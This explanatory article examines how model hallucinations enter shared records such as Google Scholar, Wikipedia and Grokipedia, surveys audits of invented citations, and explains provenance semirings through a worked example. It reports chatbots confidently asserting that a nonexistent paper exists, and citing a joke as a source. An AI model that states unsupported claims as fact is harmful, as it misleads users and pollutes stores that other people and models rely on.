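# Tracking where machine-generated claims come from: provenance algebra, probabilistic databases and the recycling of model errors

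## What does it mean to know where a machine-generated claim came from?

Provenance is the record of which inputs a piece of information came from, and how. Art dealers use the word for the chain of owners that connects a painting to its painter, and database researchers use it for the chain that connects an answer to the records behind it. Provenance matters more now that language models write much of what people and programs look up. A model's statement can end up in an encyclopaedia, a company database, a search index or the memory file of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps). These are all knowledge stores, which are shared collections of claims that people or models read from and write to. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false. Once a claim is in a store, a reader usually cannot tell from the wording whether an archivist checked it or a model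 made it up.

### From one invention to common knowledge

A hallucination is a plausible claim that a model produces without support in its sources or in fact. Estimates of how common hallucinations are depend a good deal on how they are counted. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score, which penalises wrong answers, was only 46. If that score is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly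 two thirds. The model with the most correct answers therefore need not have the lowest hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis also dropped questions that had become too easy, so none of these figures carries over to everyday use.

Questions about things that don't exist are especially risky. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models on more than 60,000 made-up terms and entities and found average hallucination rates as high as 86.7% in some cases. Even frontier models often failed to abstain, particularly when the question implied that the thing existed. "When did the bridge open?" similarly implies that there is a date to find.

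A claim invented by a chatbot misleads only one person until somebody repeats it in a source that others consult. The University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) describes how Ben Williamson, who works at the university, kept finding citations of a "phantom article" under his own name. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) reports that he followed the citations through Google Scholar and found a growing number of papers that treated the article as a citable source. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay examined what appears to be the same phantom, which by then had 43 citations. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find it. Its answer was that the paper existed, and it gave as evidence a web page from another journal that only cited the phantom. The paid version sometimes identified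 the fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the prompt.

Google Scholar's design helps explain how the phantom gained credibility. The service extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match each one to a document. If it finds no match, it may create a placeholder entry with a title and a citation count but no text. An author who finds the placeholder takes it for an obscure paper and cites it, which raises the count. According to Information Matters, a search for the title then turns up apparent confirmation, even though nobody can locate the original. Two other scholarly indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, appear not to create such entries, which Tay considers an important safeguard.

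It is less clear that a model started this particular chain. The Edinburgh account attributes it to AI, but Tay found citing papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Those papers come from such poor outlets that the dates may be wrong. People have long copied references without looking them up; Tay cites a 2003 estimate that only about a fifth of those who cite a paper have read it. Errors have also spread through Wikipedia and the sources that copy it, a process that the cartoonist Randall Munroe named "citogenesis" in 2011. In 2009 an editor gave the wrong release year, 1991, for a Casio watch. The BBC repeated it, and the BBC's reputation then made the error hard to remove, although primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989. Models can produce and repeat such errors faster, but Tay knew of no good data on how much they have added to the total.

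### The store loop and the training loop

A model's output can return to a model by two routes. In the store loop, someone writes the output to a store, and the same or another model later retrieves it without retraining. Tay's exchange with ChatGPT shows the retrieval half of this loop. ChatGPT searched the web, found a page and based its answer on the page's contents. If the page's owner deletes the false reference, the next search will not find it on that page, and the model needs no repair.

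In the training loop, developers train later models on data that includes earlier models' output. Any error a later model learns from that output is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, with no link to the page it came from. Deleting that page doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes this as an "AI-on-AI" feedback loop that may lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity over generations of models trained on earlier models' output.

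The loops are easy to confuse from the outside. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server. Within weeks Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real, Futurism reports, and later some peer-reviewed papers cited the fakes. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained the idea in terms of training. She said that most language models learn from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and that the people who filter the data cannot catch everything that looks credible. But a few weeks is very little time to collect a crawl, train a model on it and release the result, whereas a web search can pick up a new preprint almost at once, so retrieval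 may well explain much of the early repetition. The experiment is also evidence only about how models repeat false claims, since people invented this one.

### The bridge

Suppose a user asks a model when a bridge opened. The model has no evidence for the date but answers "1931". The user saves the model's summary in a store, a wiki editor copies the date from the summary, and a blogger copies it from the wiki. An archivist who has seen none of this scans an old document that also gives 1931. The store also contains a date for a nearby tunnel.

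| Record | Content | Where it came from | Token | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's summary | Bridge opened in 1931 | The model's own statement | m | 0.7 |
| Wiki page | Bridge opened in 1931 | The model's summary | m | the same 0.7 |
| Blog post | Bridge opened in 1931 | The wiki page | m | the same 0.7 |
| Archive scan | Bridge opened in 1931 | An old document | a | 0.6 |
| Tunnel record | Tunnel opened in 1935 | A separate source | t | 0.9 |

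A token here is a label for one base record, not a word fragment of the kind language models process. The wiki page and the blog post get no tokens because they are relays, reports that repeat an earlier report without adding a new observation. An evidence root is one distinct underlying observation, however many reports repeat it. The store therefore holds four records of the bridge's date but at most two roots, and the model's statement barely qualifies as a root.

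Whoever keeps the store estimates the probabilities. The keeper does not know that the model was guessing, and gives its statement 0.7 because similar statements from it have mostly held up. The scan gets 0.6 because it is blurred. Each number is the chance that the record is sound, and each record's soundness is independent of the others'. An unsound record may still contain the right year by luck.

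A database keeps its records as rows in tables, such as one table for bridges and another for tunnels, each with columns for name and opening year. A query is a question put to the tables. A join pairs rows from two tables when they meet some condition. To find out whether the bridge is older than the tunnel, the database pairs every bridge record with the tunnel record and keeps the pairs in which the bridge has the earlier year. All four pairs meet this condition. Three depend on m and t, and one depends on a and t. An ordinary database would return "yes" and discard the pairs, but provenance semirings, an algebra from database theory, keep track of them.

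### How stores note their sources

Most stores do something simpler. Wikidata, the free database that supplies structured facts to Wikipedia, holds statements made up of an item, a property and a value, such as the bridge, its opening date and 1931. Editors can attach references to a statement, giving details such as the publication that contains the claim, a web address and the date on which the editor looked it up. One standard label marks a value as an import from a Wikipedia edition, which makes it clear that the reference is a relay. But an editor could also attach the wiki page and the blog post to the bridge's date as two ordinary references, and their form would not show that the blogger had copied the wiki.

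In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a vocabulary for describing longer chains. It covers entities (documents, data, images), activities that use or produce them, agents who bear responsibility, and the relations between these. In PROV's terms, the blog post "wasDerivedFrom" the wiki page, the wiki page "wasDerivedFrom" the summary, and the summary "wasGeneratedBy" a run of the model. Anyone who follows those links backwards will arrive at m, but only if each person along the way recorded the link, which PROV cannot enforce. The basic derivation link also doesn't specify how inputs combine. If the answer "the bridge is older" has links to m, a and t, those links don't show that t is indispensable while either m or a would be enough for the bridge.

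Nanopublications package a single claim together with its source. Menotti, Marchesin and colleagues count more than ten million in public circulation, used mainly in the life sciences (*Provenance-Driven Nanopublications*). Each consists of linked sets of statements: the claim, where it came from, who published it and when, and a head that ties the parts together. The paper's worked example is a claim that the gene ANP32A acts as a tumour suppressor in pancreatic cancer. It comes from CoreKB, a database of over 230,000 links between genes and cancers that a program extracted from scientific papers. The provenance part uses PROV's "wasDerivedFrom", but the link leads to CoreKB's home page. A reader learns that a program produced the claim and which database it came from, but not which papers the program extracted it from.

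That gap exists because the format is designed for one source per claim. If ten papers support a claim about a gene and two contradict it, a standard nanopublication cannot record the disagreement. Menotti and colleagues therefore added an optional part that lists the supporting and conflicting evidence, with room for estimates of its reliability, and published 197,511 CoreKB claims in the extended form. They also had three language models assess 45,649 of the claims as outside judges, but the models' independence is doubtful. Models that learned from the same biomedical literature may be repeating the papers' conclusions when they agree with them, much as the blogger repeats the wiki.

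### Four jobs for provenance

People want different things from a record of origin, and a record that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another.

In the most modest sense, knowing where a claim came from means being able to name its source, so that a reader can check it. One link is enough if it leads to a real source. Tay describes how academic search tools can ensure that it does. The tool gives every retrieved passage an identifier, and the model cites only by identifier. An ordinary program then checks each identifier against the passages and replaces it with the full reference, so the model cannot make up an author or title in the reference. The method depends on a closed, curated collection, so chatbots that search the open web cannot easily adopt it.

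Preventing double counting requires tracing every record back to its root and noticing where the chains meet. Even if the blogger honestly credits the wiki and the wiki editor honestly credits the summary, a reader who checks only one step back from each still sees three sources. If those were three independent witnesses, each sound with probability 0.7, the chance that at least one was sound would be 1 − 0.3³, or 0.973. With a single root behind all three, the chance stays at 0.7.

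Withdrawing a claim requires following the same links in the other direction. Suppose the keeper learns that the model was guessing and wants to remove m. The keeper must find everything built on the summary, even the blog post whose author never saw it. The keeper must also know what can stay, such as the answer about the tunnel, which loses three of its four supports but still has the archive scan. In the bixonimania case, which lacked such links, the two fake studies are no longer on the preprint server, but their removal does not by itself correct the papers that cite them.

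Sorting training data requires less detail about where text came from, but for far more text. A developer who wants to limit the share of model-written text in a crawl doesn't need the history of each sentence. Labeling each document "a person wrote this" or "a model wrote this" might be enough. Covering the whole crawl is difficult because the labels have to survive copying. A single label for the whole document also can't show that the blog post has a human author but a machine-generated date.

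### Origin and truth

A complete record of a claim's origin does not establish that the claim is true. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, stated that microscopic bees power computers and cited an April Fool's joke as its source. A citation can also lead to a real and serious work that does not support the statement attached to it. Tay calls this fault "citation unfaithfulness", and checking whether the work exists will not catch it.

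It is just as common for a claim to be true without a documented source. A wiki statement with no reference may be correct, and someone who watched the bridge open may remember the year without a document to prove it. If the archive's document is accurate, the bridge did open in 1931, and the model guessed the right year with nothing to support it. Shao's definition requires a hallucination to be inaccurate or to contain something fabricated, so it is debatable whether that guess counts as one.

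Tracing the date to the model therefore removes a reason to believe it but does not refute it. The three records that seemed to agree all repeat one guess. The remaining evidence for 1931 is the blurred scan, so the sensible next step is to find a better copy of the document.

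## How much machine-made error has entered shared records?

The share of text that models have written is a poor guide to how much error they have added, because authorship doesn't determine accuracy. If the archivist asks a model to tidy the catalogue note for the scan of the bridge document, a detector may flag the note even though nothing in it is invented, while the blogger's wrong date, "1931", will pass as human because it was typed by hand. Researchers have estimated the machine-written share of the web as a whole. To measure error, they have mostly had to rely on citations, because anyone with a good index can check whether a cited paper exists.

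### How much of the web models have written

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study by the US-based Pew Research Center, sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. Open Pangram, a detector that looks for statistical patterns in wording, scored each page from 0 (all human) to 1 (all machine). The study counted pages scoring 0.2 or more as showing signs of AI authorship, so this category includes human text that a model has substantially edited. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages fell into it.

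The detector flagged about 1% of pages in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and most of those were probably false alarms. An error of that size hardly affects the 10%, but it matters more for .edu and .gov sites, where the detector flagged only about 1% of pages in 2026 and perhaps half of those were false alarms. Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96%. Because most pages are human-written, however, they would agree on most pages by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. The two detectors' overall percentages were close, so those percentages are more trustworthy than the verdict on any one page.

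The 10% covers pages of all ages, including many older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release on 30 November 2022, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and they are not a random sample. Blogs and news sites are probably overrepresented, because their software often adds a date automatically. The share among all recent pages may therefore be higher or lower than 35%.

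Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found the same percentage as Pew using a different archive. They drew monthly samples of newly published sites from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph of each page through Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025, models had written or helped to write about 35% of new sites. The match with Pew is weaker support than it looks, because there is no particular reason for the two figures to coincide. Pew's covers dated pages from the whole period since late 2022, while this one covers only sites that were new in a given month. Both also depend on detectors from one company, so a human style that one misclassifies as machine-written would probably be misclassified by the other.

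### Whether the web has become less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether false claims became more common as machine text spread. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to five checkable claims from each page. Fifty paid annotators then looked for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or lacking enough evidence. Each month's error rate was the share of claims they marked as refuted. It was slightly lower in months with more machine text (correlation of −0.19), but a correlation that weak could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27).

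This result offers little reassurance, partly because the test was small. Each annotator checked claims from five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles, or seven or eight a month. With 33 monthly points, a correlation must reach about 0.34 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The error rate also counts only claims that reliable evidence contradicts. If the bridge's date had been in the sample and the annotator had found no other source for it, the annotator would have marked it "not enough evidence" and the error rate would not have risen. And because the test compares months, it cannot show whether machine-written pages contain more false claims than human-written ones. Most US adults in an accompanying survey believed they were seeing more false information as AI content spread, and the test results don't rule that out.

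### Counting papers that do not exist

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv (preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities) and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles).

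Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of references. A model then removed entries that were not academic works and re-read titles that the software had garbled, which left 1.54% unmatched. A last search in Google Scholar found some of the rest. Real papers that were obscure or badly formatted could still go unmatched, but they had done so at a fairly steady rate until late 2022. The team took that earlier rate as a baseline and attributed only the excess to models. If 5 references in 1,000 had no match before 2023 and 9 in 1,000 have none now, the method attributes 4 in 1,000 to models, without identifying which four.

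By August 2025 the excess reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented citations for all of 2025, but their data stop in August, so the total depends on the trend having continued through December. Nearly two thirds of the August count comes from PubMed Central, where they appear to have scaled up from the 10% sample.

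The excess includes the effect of anything that changed after 2022, but there are good reasons to attribute most of it to models. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate was higher where abstracts showed more signs of model use (a correlation of 0.44). The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which produce citations automatically. Many more papers now contain a few suspect references among sound ones, while papers in which at least half the references had no match became only slightly more common, except in SSRN.

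Checks before publication catch few invented references. An estimated 78.8% got past arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically audit reference lists, although the manuscripts they rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in those they accepted. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Some of the references counted as invented may be real works missing from the indexes, so there was no reason to delete them. This would change the conclusion only if peer review were removing a great many of the others.

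### Why the counts differ

A Lancet audit of biomedical papers, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), also covered about 2.5 million papers but found far fewer fabricated references. It identified 4,046 of them in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The two estimates differ widely even for the same period. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. If those papers had the audit's average of about 39 checked references each, roughly 0.013% of the references were fabricated, about a twentieth of the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August.

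Much of the difference probably arises because the teams examined different references. Topaz and colleagues checked only those with a PubMed identifier, the catalogue number of a real record. They compared the title in the reference with the one in the record and, where the two disagreed, searched four databases for the claimed title. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit would include it only if a person or program had attached another paper's identifier to it. The audit left out the 23% of references without an identifier. Most of those are websites, books and reports, but an invented journal article would normally be among them too.

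The Lancet count is almost certainly too low. A blind check of 500 entries confirmed 91% of the system's fabrication labels, but nobody measured how many fabricated references it missed. Zhao and colleagues also call their total a lower bound, because their matching allows for misspelt titles. But it is a lower bound only if ordinary matching failures have stayed as common as they were before 2023. Such failures may be more common now if, for instance, the newest real papers have not yet appeared in the indexes.

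Using a different method, Topaz's group also found the sharpest increase in mid-2024, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). But the cause could not be determined from the audit, according to Practical Neurology. Paper mills (businesses that sell manufactured papers) and deliberate misconduct can also produce fake references.

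Studies of computing conferences count the papers that contain invented references, checking suspect papers by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences on language processing, considering only references that mentioned those conferences or arXiv. Software flagged 2,950 papers, and manual checks found at least one invented reference in 295 of them, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The researchers stopped checking a paper once they had found one, so the total number of invented references is unknown.

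*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) covered 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. It found invalid references in 1.61% of the 2025 papers, but the average for 2020 to 2024 was already 0.89%. The count includes real papers cited under badly wrong titles as well as papers that nobody could trace, and people were making both kinds of error before ChatGPT. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre et al., 2027) used the narrowest definition, counting only references with verifiably false details, such as impossible page numbers. It found 3 such references at one computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

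| Study | Papers | What counts | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, 10% sample | Unmatched titles above the pre-2023 rate | 0.27% of references (August 2025) |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, open access | Titles found nowhere, among references with a PubMed identifier | 0.36% of papers (early 2026) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language-processing conferences | Hand-checked inventions, among references mentioning ACL venues or arXiv | 2.59% of papers (2025) |
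| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conferences | Hand-checked untraceable papers and wrong titles | 1.61% of papers (2025) |
| Denny and colleagues | One computing education conference | Hand-checked references with verifiably false details | 2.3% of papers (2026) |

Checking references by hand is slow. Xu's team needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530. But software alone raises too many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty, in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones.

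### Evidence that the errors come back

All these studies measure how many invented references get into papers. They offer much less evidence that later authors pick up these references and cite them again, and they mostly infer that this happens.

Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles that match no real publication but that Google Scholar already lists as references in other papers. Sakai and colleagues give the example of a 2025 paper that cites a study of "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from the 2024 ACL conference. No such study exists, but Google Scholar has an entry for it, and at least one other paper cites it. Copying is only one explanation for such repeated citations. Two authors who put similar questions to the same model may each receive the same invented title. Their citations would then share a single origin even though neither author had seen the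 other's paper.

The errors that researchers have traced from paper to paper did not clearly start with a model. The most repeated invalid reference in Xu and colleagues' collection appears in 16 papers. It gives the wrong title for AugMix, a real study of image recognition, and probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions. Copying references without checking them would spread a model's invented reference just as well. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, and 41.5% said they paste in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Nearly three quarters of those who answered a question about preparing references rely on Google Scholar's "cite" button.

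The audit by Zhao and colleagues could leave the most frequently cited invented references out of its total, because its last step accepts a title as valid if Google Scholar shows consistent evidence that several papers cite it. The nonexistent article attributed to Ben Williamson, which has 43 citations, might well pass that test.

There is only an argument that models learn invented references through training. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers often train models on the same open-access papers, but their audit did not test whether any model had learned the references.

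Researchers have measured retrieval more directly, but without checking whether what models retrieve is true. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classed about 16% of the sources the chatbots cited as AI-generated. Chatbots therefore do draw on machine-written pages, but the 16% measures only authorship, and some of those pages may be accurate.

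One of the largest machine-written sources is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. xAI's model, Grok, writes the articles, many of which began as copies of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia had about 885,000 articles at launch and now has more than six million. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites a March 2026 analysis by the company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million.

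DiResta and Robertson found no sign that any Grokipedia article had changed between 24 April and early August 2026. About 13,000 suggested edits were waiting for a decision, so a reader who spotted a mistake could not get it corrected, and chatbots could go on citing the page. According to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), updates resumed in late September, but articles are still often out of date.

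Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him. Grok seemed to have invented only seven of them, including an award from Manhattan College. Neither his list nor the Ahrefs count shows whether a chatbot has repeated any of these errors to a user. A second article credits him with 19 years in minor-league baseball, because Grok confused him with another Bill Adair, who died in 2002. Each baseball detail may have a sound source, so a reader who followed the references could find real documents about the other man.

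## How does provenance algebra record the way a claim was derived?

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced a notation that records how sources were combined, as well as naming them as a list of references does. The three were working on Orchestra, a system through which organisations share data directly with one another. In slides from the same year, Green and colleagues said they wanted provenance in Orchestra to decide which data to trust and to carry deletions through to everything derived from the deleted data.

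Green and colleagues noticed that four existing kinds of database calculated with row labels in strikingly similar ways. The label was a true-or-false condition in databases with incomplete information, an event in probabilistic databases, and the number of copies of a row in databases that allow duplicates. Some data warehouses labelled each answer with the set of rows that had contributed to it. In all four cases, queries combined labels in one way when they merged rows and in another when they paired them.

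### Adding and multiplying labels

The labels must belong to a commutative semiring, which is a set with an addition, a multiplication and two elements, 0 and 1. Subtraction isn't required. The order and grouping of terms don't affect a sum or a product. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Multiplication distributes over addition, so u·(v + w) = u·v + u·w. The whole numbers from 0 upwards obey these laws, and so do true and false, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication.

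An annotated relation is a table in which every row carries a label from the semiring. Formally, it is a function that assigns a label to every possible row, and only finitely many rows get a label other than 0. The label 0 means that a row is absent, and 1 means that it is present unconditionally. Addition represents alternative ways of obtaining a row, and multiplication represents the joint use of several rows. Four rules determine the labels in a query's answer.

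| Operation | Effect on the rows | Label of each resulting row |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Puts the rows of tables R and S into one table | Label in R + label in S |
| Projection | Keeps some columns and merges rows that have become identical | Sum of the merged rows' labels |
| Join | Pairs matching rows from R and S | Label in R · label in S |
| Selection | Keeps the rows that meet a condition | Label · 1 if the row meets it, label · 0 if not |

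In the bridge example, the token m labels the model's summary and its two copies, a labels the archive scan, and t labels the tunnel record.

To find out whether the bridge is older than the tunnel, the database joins the two tables, which gives the four pairs the labels m·t, m·t, m·t and a·t. All four pass the selection, which multiplies each label by 1. A projection then discards every column and merges the pairs into a single "yes". The label of that answer is

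mt + mt + mt + at = 3mt + at.

This is a provenance polynomial. The coefficient 3 means that three of the four derivations use the same two tokens.

The database could also merge the bridge rows first, which gives them the joint label 3m + a, and then join them with the tunnel. The answer's label would be (3m + a)·t, which is the same polynomial because multiplication distributes over addition. Databases often reorder queries like this to save time. Green and colleagues proved that a standard set of reordering rules holds for annotated relations exactly when the labels form a commutative semiring.

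That set leaves out two rules that hold for tables without duplicates, namely that a table's union with itself and its join with itself both equal the original table. Suppose someone writes the bridge query with an unnecessary join of the bridge table with itself on the bridge's name. The answer is still "yes", but its label becomes (3m + a)²t = 9m²t + 6mat + a²t, which represents sixteen derivations instead of four. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, point out that semiring provenance generally depends on the wording of a query, except in its true-or-false form. A coefficient only counts ways in which one particular query reaches the answer, so a large one is not a sign of strong evidence.

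### Why polynomials are the most general form

The keeper of the store can replace each token in a polynomial with a value and carry out the additions and multiplications. The result is a count, a security level or something else, depending on the semiring. Green and colleagues proved that this gives the same result as labelling the rows with those values before running the query.

Their proof uses homomorphisms, which are translations from one semiring to another that preserve sums, products, 0 and 1. It covers positive queries, which use only union, projection, join, selection and the renaming of columns. These operations only add and multiply labels, so translating the labels before the query gives the same result as translating them afterward. Polynomials satisfy only the laws that hold in every commutative semiring, so any choice of values for the tokens extends to exactly one translation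 of all polynomials. In a worked example, one answer had the polynomial 2r² + rs. With five copies of row r and one of row s, this equals 50 + 5 = 55, the number of copies that the query returns on a table with those duplicates.

The keeper therefore only needs to store the label *3mt + at* once, and can decide later what to calculate from it. Substitution also helps when somebody discovers a copy late. If the wiki page and the blog post had started with their own tokens, *w* and *b*, the answer's label would have been *mt + wt + bt + at*, which looks like four separate grounds. When the keeper learns that both texts come from the summary, substituting *m* for *w* and *b* gives *3mt + at* without running the query again.

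### What the simpler forms leave out

Most uses of provenance don't need the full polynomial. The table shows four simpler forms and the result each gives for the bridge query.

| Form | Addition | Multiplication | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Ordinary sum | Ordinary product | Every token is 1 | 4 |
| Why-provenance | Pool the sets | Merge each set on one side with each on the other | Each token is a set of its own | {m, t} and {a, t} |
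| Security level | Lower level | Higher level | m and t public, a secret | Public |
| Best-derivation score | Larger number | Ordinary product | m = 0.7, a = 0.6, t = 0.9 | 0.63 |

The count is 3·1·1 + 1·1 = 4. It doesn't show which records were used, so three copies of a guess plus one archive scan give the same total as four documents by four witnesses.

Why-provenance lists the sets of records that are each enough to derive the answer. It does not record how many times a derivation occurs or how many times a derivation uses the same record. This helps with the bridge, where the three copies of {m, t} become one. They merge only because the keeper has already traced them to m. With the separate tokens w and b, the result would have been four sets.

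Green and colleagues used "why-provenance" differently, for the plain set {m, a, t} of all contributing records. Other papers call that set "lineage", which here means the true-or-false formula, (m and t) or (a and t). Like PROV's basic links, the plain set does not show which records are indispensable. In an example from Green and colleagues, two answers had the same contributing records, r and s, but one had the polynomial 2r² + rs and the other 2s² + rs. If r is untrustworthy, the first answer has no derivation left, while the second still follows from s alone. Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza (2023), in *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics*, show that both the plain set and the formula can be obtained from why-provenance in the sense used here. Merging all its sets into one gives the plain set, and dropping any set that contains a smaller one gives the formula.

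The security levels come from *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) and run from public through confidential, secret and top secret to "never available". Someone who uses two records together needs clearance for the more restricted one. When a claim can be derived in several ways, clearance for the least restricted derivation is enough. If the archive keeps its scan secret and the other records are public, the answer is public, since anyone can derive it from the summary and the tunnel record. The public's only basis for the bridge's date is then a model's guess, which the security level does not show.

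The best-derivation score multiplies the values within each derivation and keeps the largest product. The summary and the tunnel record give 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the scan and the tunnel record give 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the score is 0.63. Because the score ignores every derivation but the best, it is lower than the probability that at least one derivation is sound.

### When a claim supports itself

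Citations can run in a circle. Suppose someone asks the wiki editor for a source, and the editor adds a reference to the blog post, which had copied the date from the wiki. Let x be the label of the wiki's date and r a token for the blog post's link to the wiki. The date now rests either on the model's summary or on a text that itself cites the date, so

x = m + r·x.

Substituting the right-hand side for x gives m + rm + r²x, and repeating the step gives m + rm + r²m + r³x. The expansion never ends because another derivation can always go round the circle once more.

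A solution to such an equation is a fixpoint, a value of x that the right-hand side maps to itself. The usual way to find one is to start with x = 0, as if nothing had been established yet, and repeatedly substitute the result into the right-hand side. This gives 0, m, m + rm, m + rm + r²m and so on. If the labels are counts and m = r = 1, the values 0, 1, 2, 3, ... grow without limit. The equation is then x = 1 + x, which no whole number satisfies, so Green and colleagues add infinity to the numbers to give it a solution. The date therefore counts as having infinitely many derivations, even though they all come from one guess and one circular citation.

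The circle does no harm in an absorptive semiring, which is one where 1 + s = 1 for every s. In words, if something holds unconditionally, another way of deriving it under some condition adds nothing. It follows that

m + r·m = m·(1 + r) = m·1 = m.

The calculation now runs 0, m, m and stops. The recorded self-citation adds nothing to the date's support, whatever the value of r.

Starting from 0 matters because the equation may have several solutions, and starting there leads to the least one. For example, with best-derivation scores, m = 0.7 and a perfectly reliable link (r = 1), the equation is x = max(0.7, x), which 0.7, 0.8 and 1 all satisfy. Two pages that support each other with complete certainty are therefore consistent with the equation, but only the least solution, 0.7, excludes support that comes from the circle itself. Without the summary, the equation would be x = r·x, whose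 least solution is 0, so pages that cite only each other have no support.

According to Sen and colleagues, true-or-false formulas, security levels and best-derivation scores (which they call the Viterbi semiring) are absorptive. Counts, polynomials and why-provenance are not. Why-provenance does reach a solution for the wiki's date, but it contains two sets, {m} and {m, r}. Anyone who counted the sets would mistake the circular citation for a second line of support. Converting the sets to a true-or-false formula removes {m, r} and leaves m.

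The same holds for circles of any length. Fan, Koutris and Roy (2025) prove this in *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* by drawing each derivation as a tree, with the conclusion at the top and base records at the bottom. If a claim appears twice on one path down the tree, they cut out everything between the two appearances and move the lower part up. The shorter tree still derives the conclusion, and it uses only records that the longer one used. The longer tree's label is therefore the shorter tree's label multiplied by something, so absorption removes the longer label.

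This works only if someone recorded the link. If the blogger did not credit the wiki, the keeper has no r and may treat the blog post as an original report with its own token, b. The equation becomes x = m + b, which has no circular term to absorb. If the keeper trusts the blog at 0.8, the best score for the date rises from 0.7 to 0.8, although nobody has observed anything new.

### Recursive queries and rival definitions

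Citation chains can have any number of steps, so a query that traces them must be recursive. Database theorists write such queries in Datalog, a language of if–then rules. One rule might be that a page supports the date if it took the date from a root, and another that a page supports the date if it cites a page that does. Each derived claim gets an equation like the one for x, and the database solves all the equations together, again by calculating repeatedly from 0.

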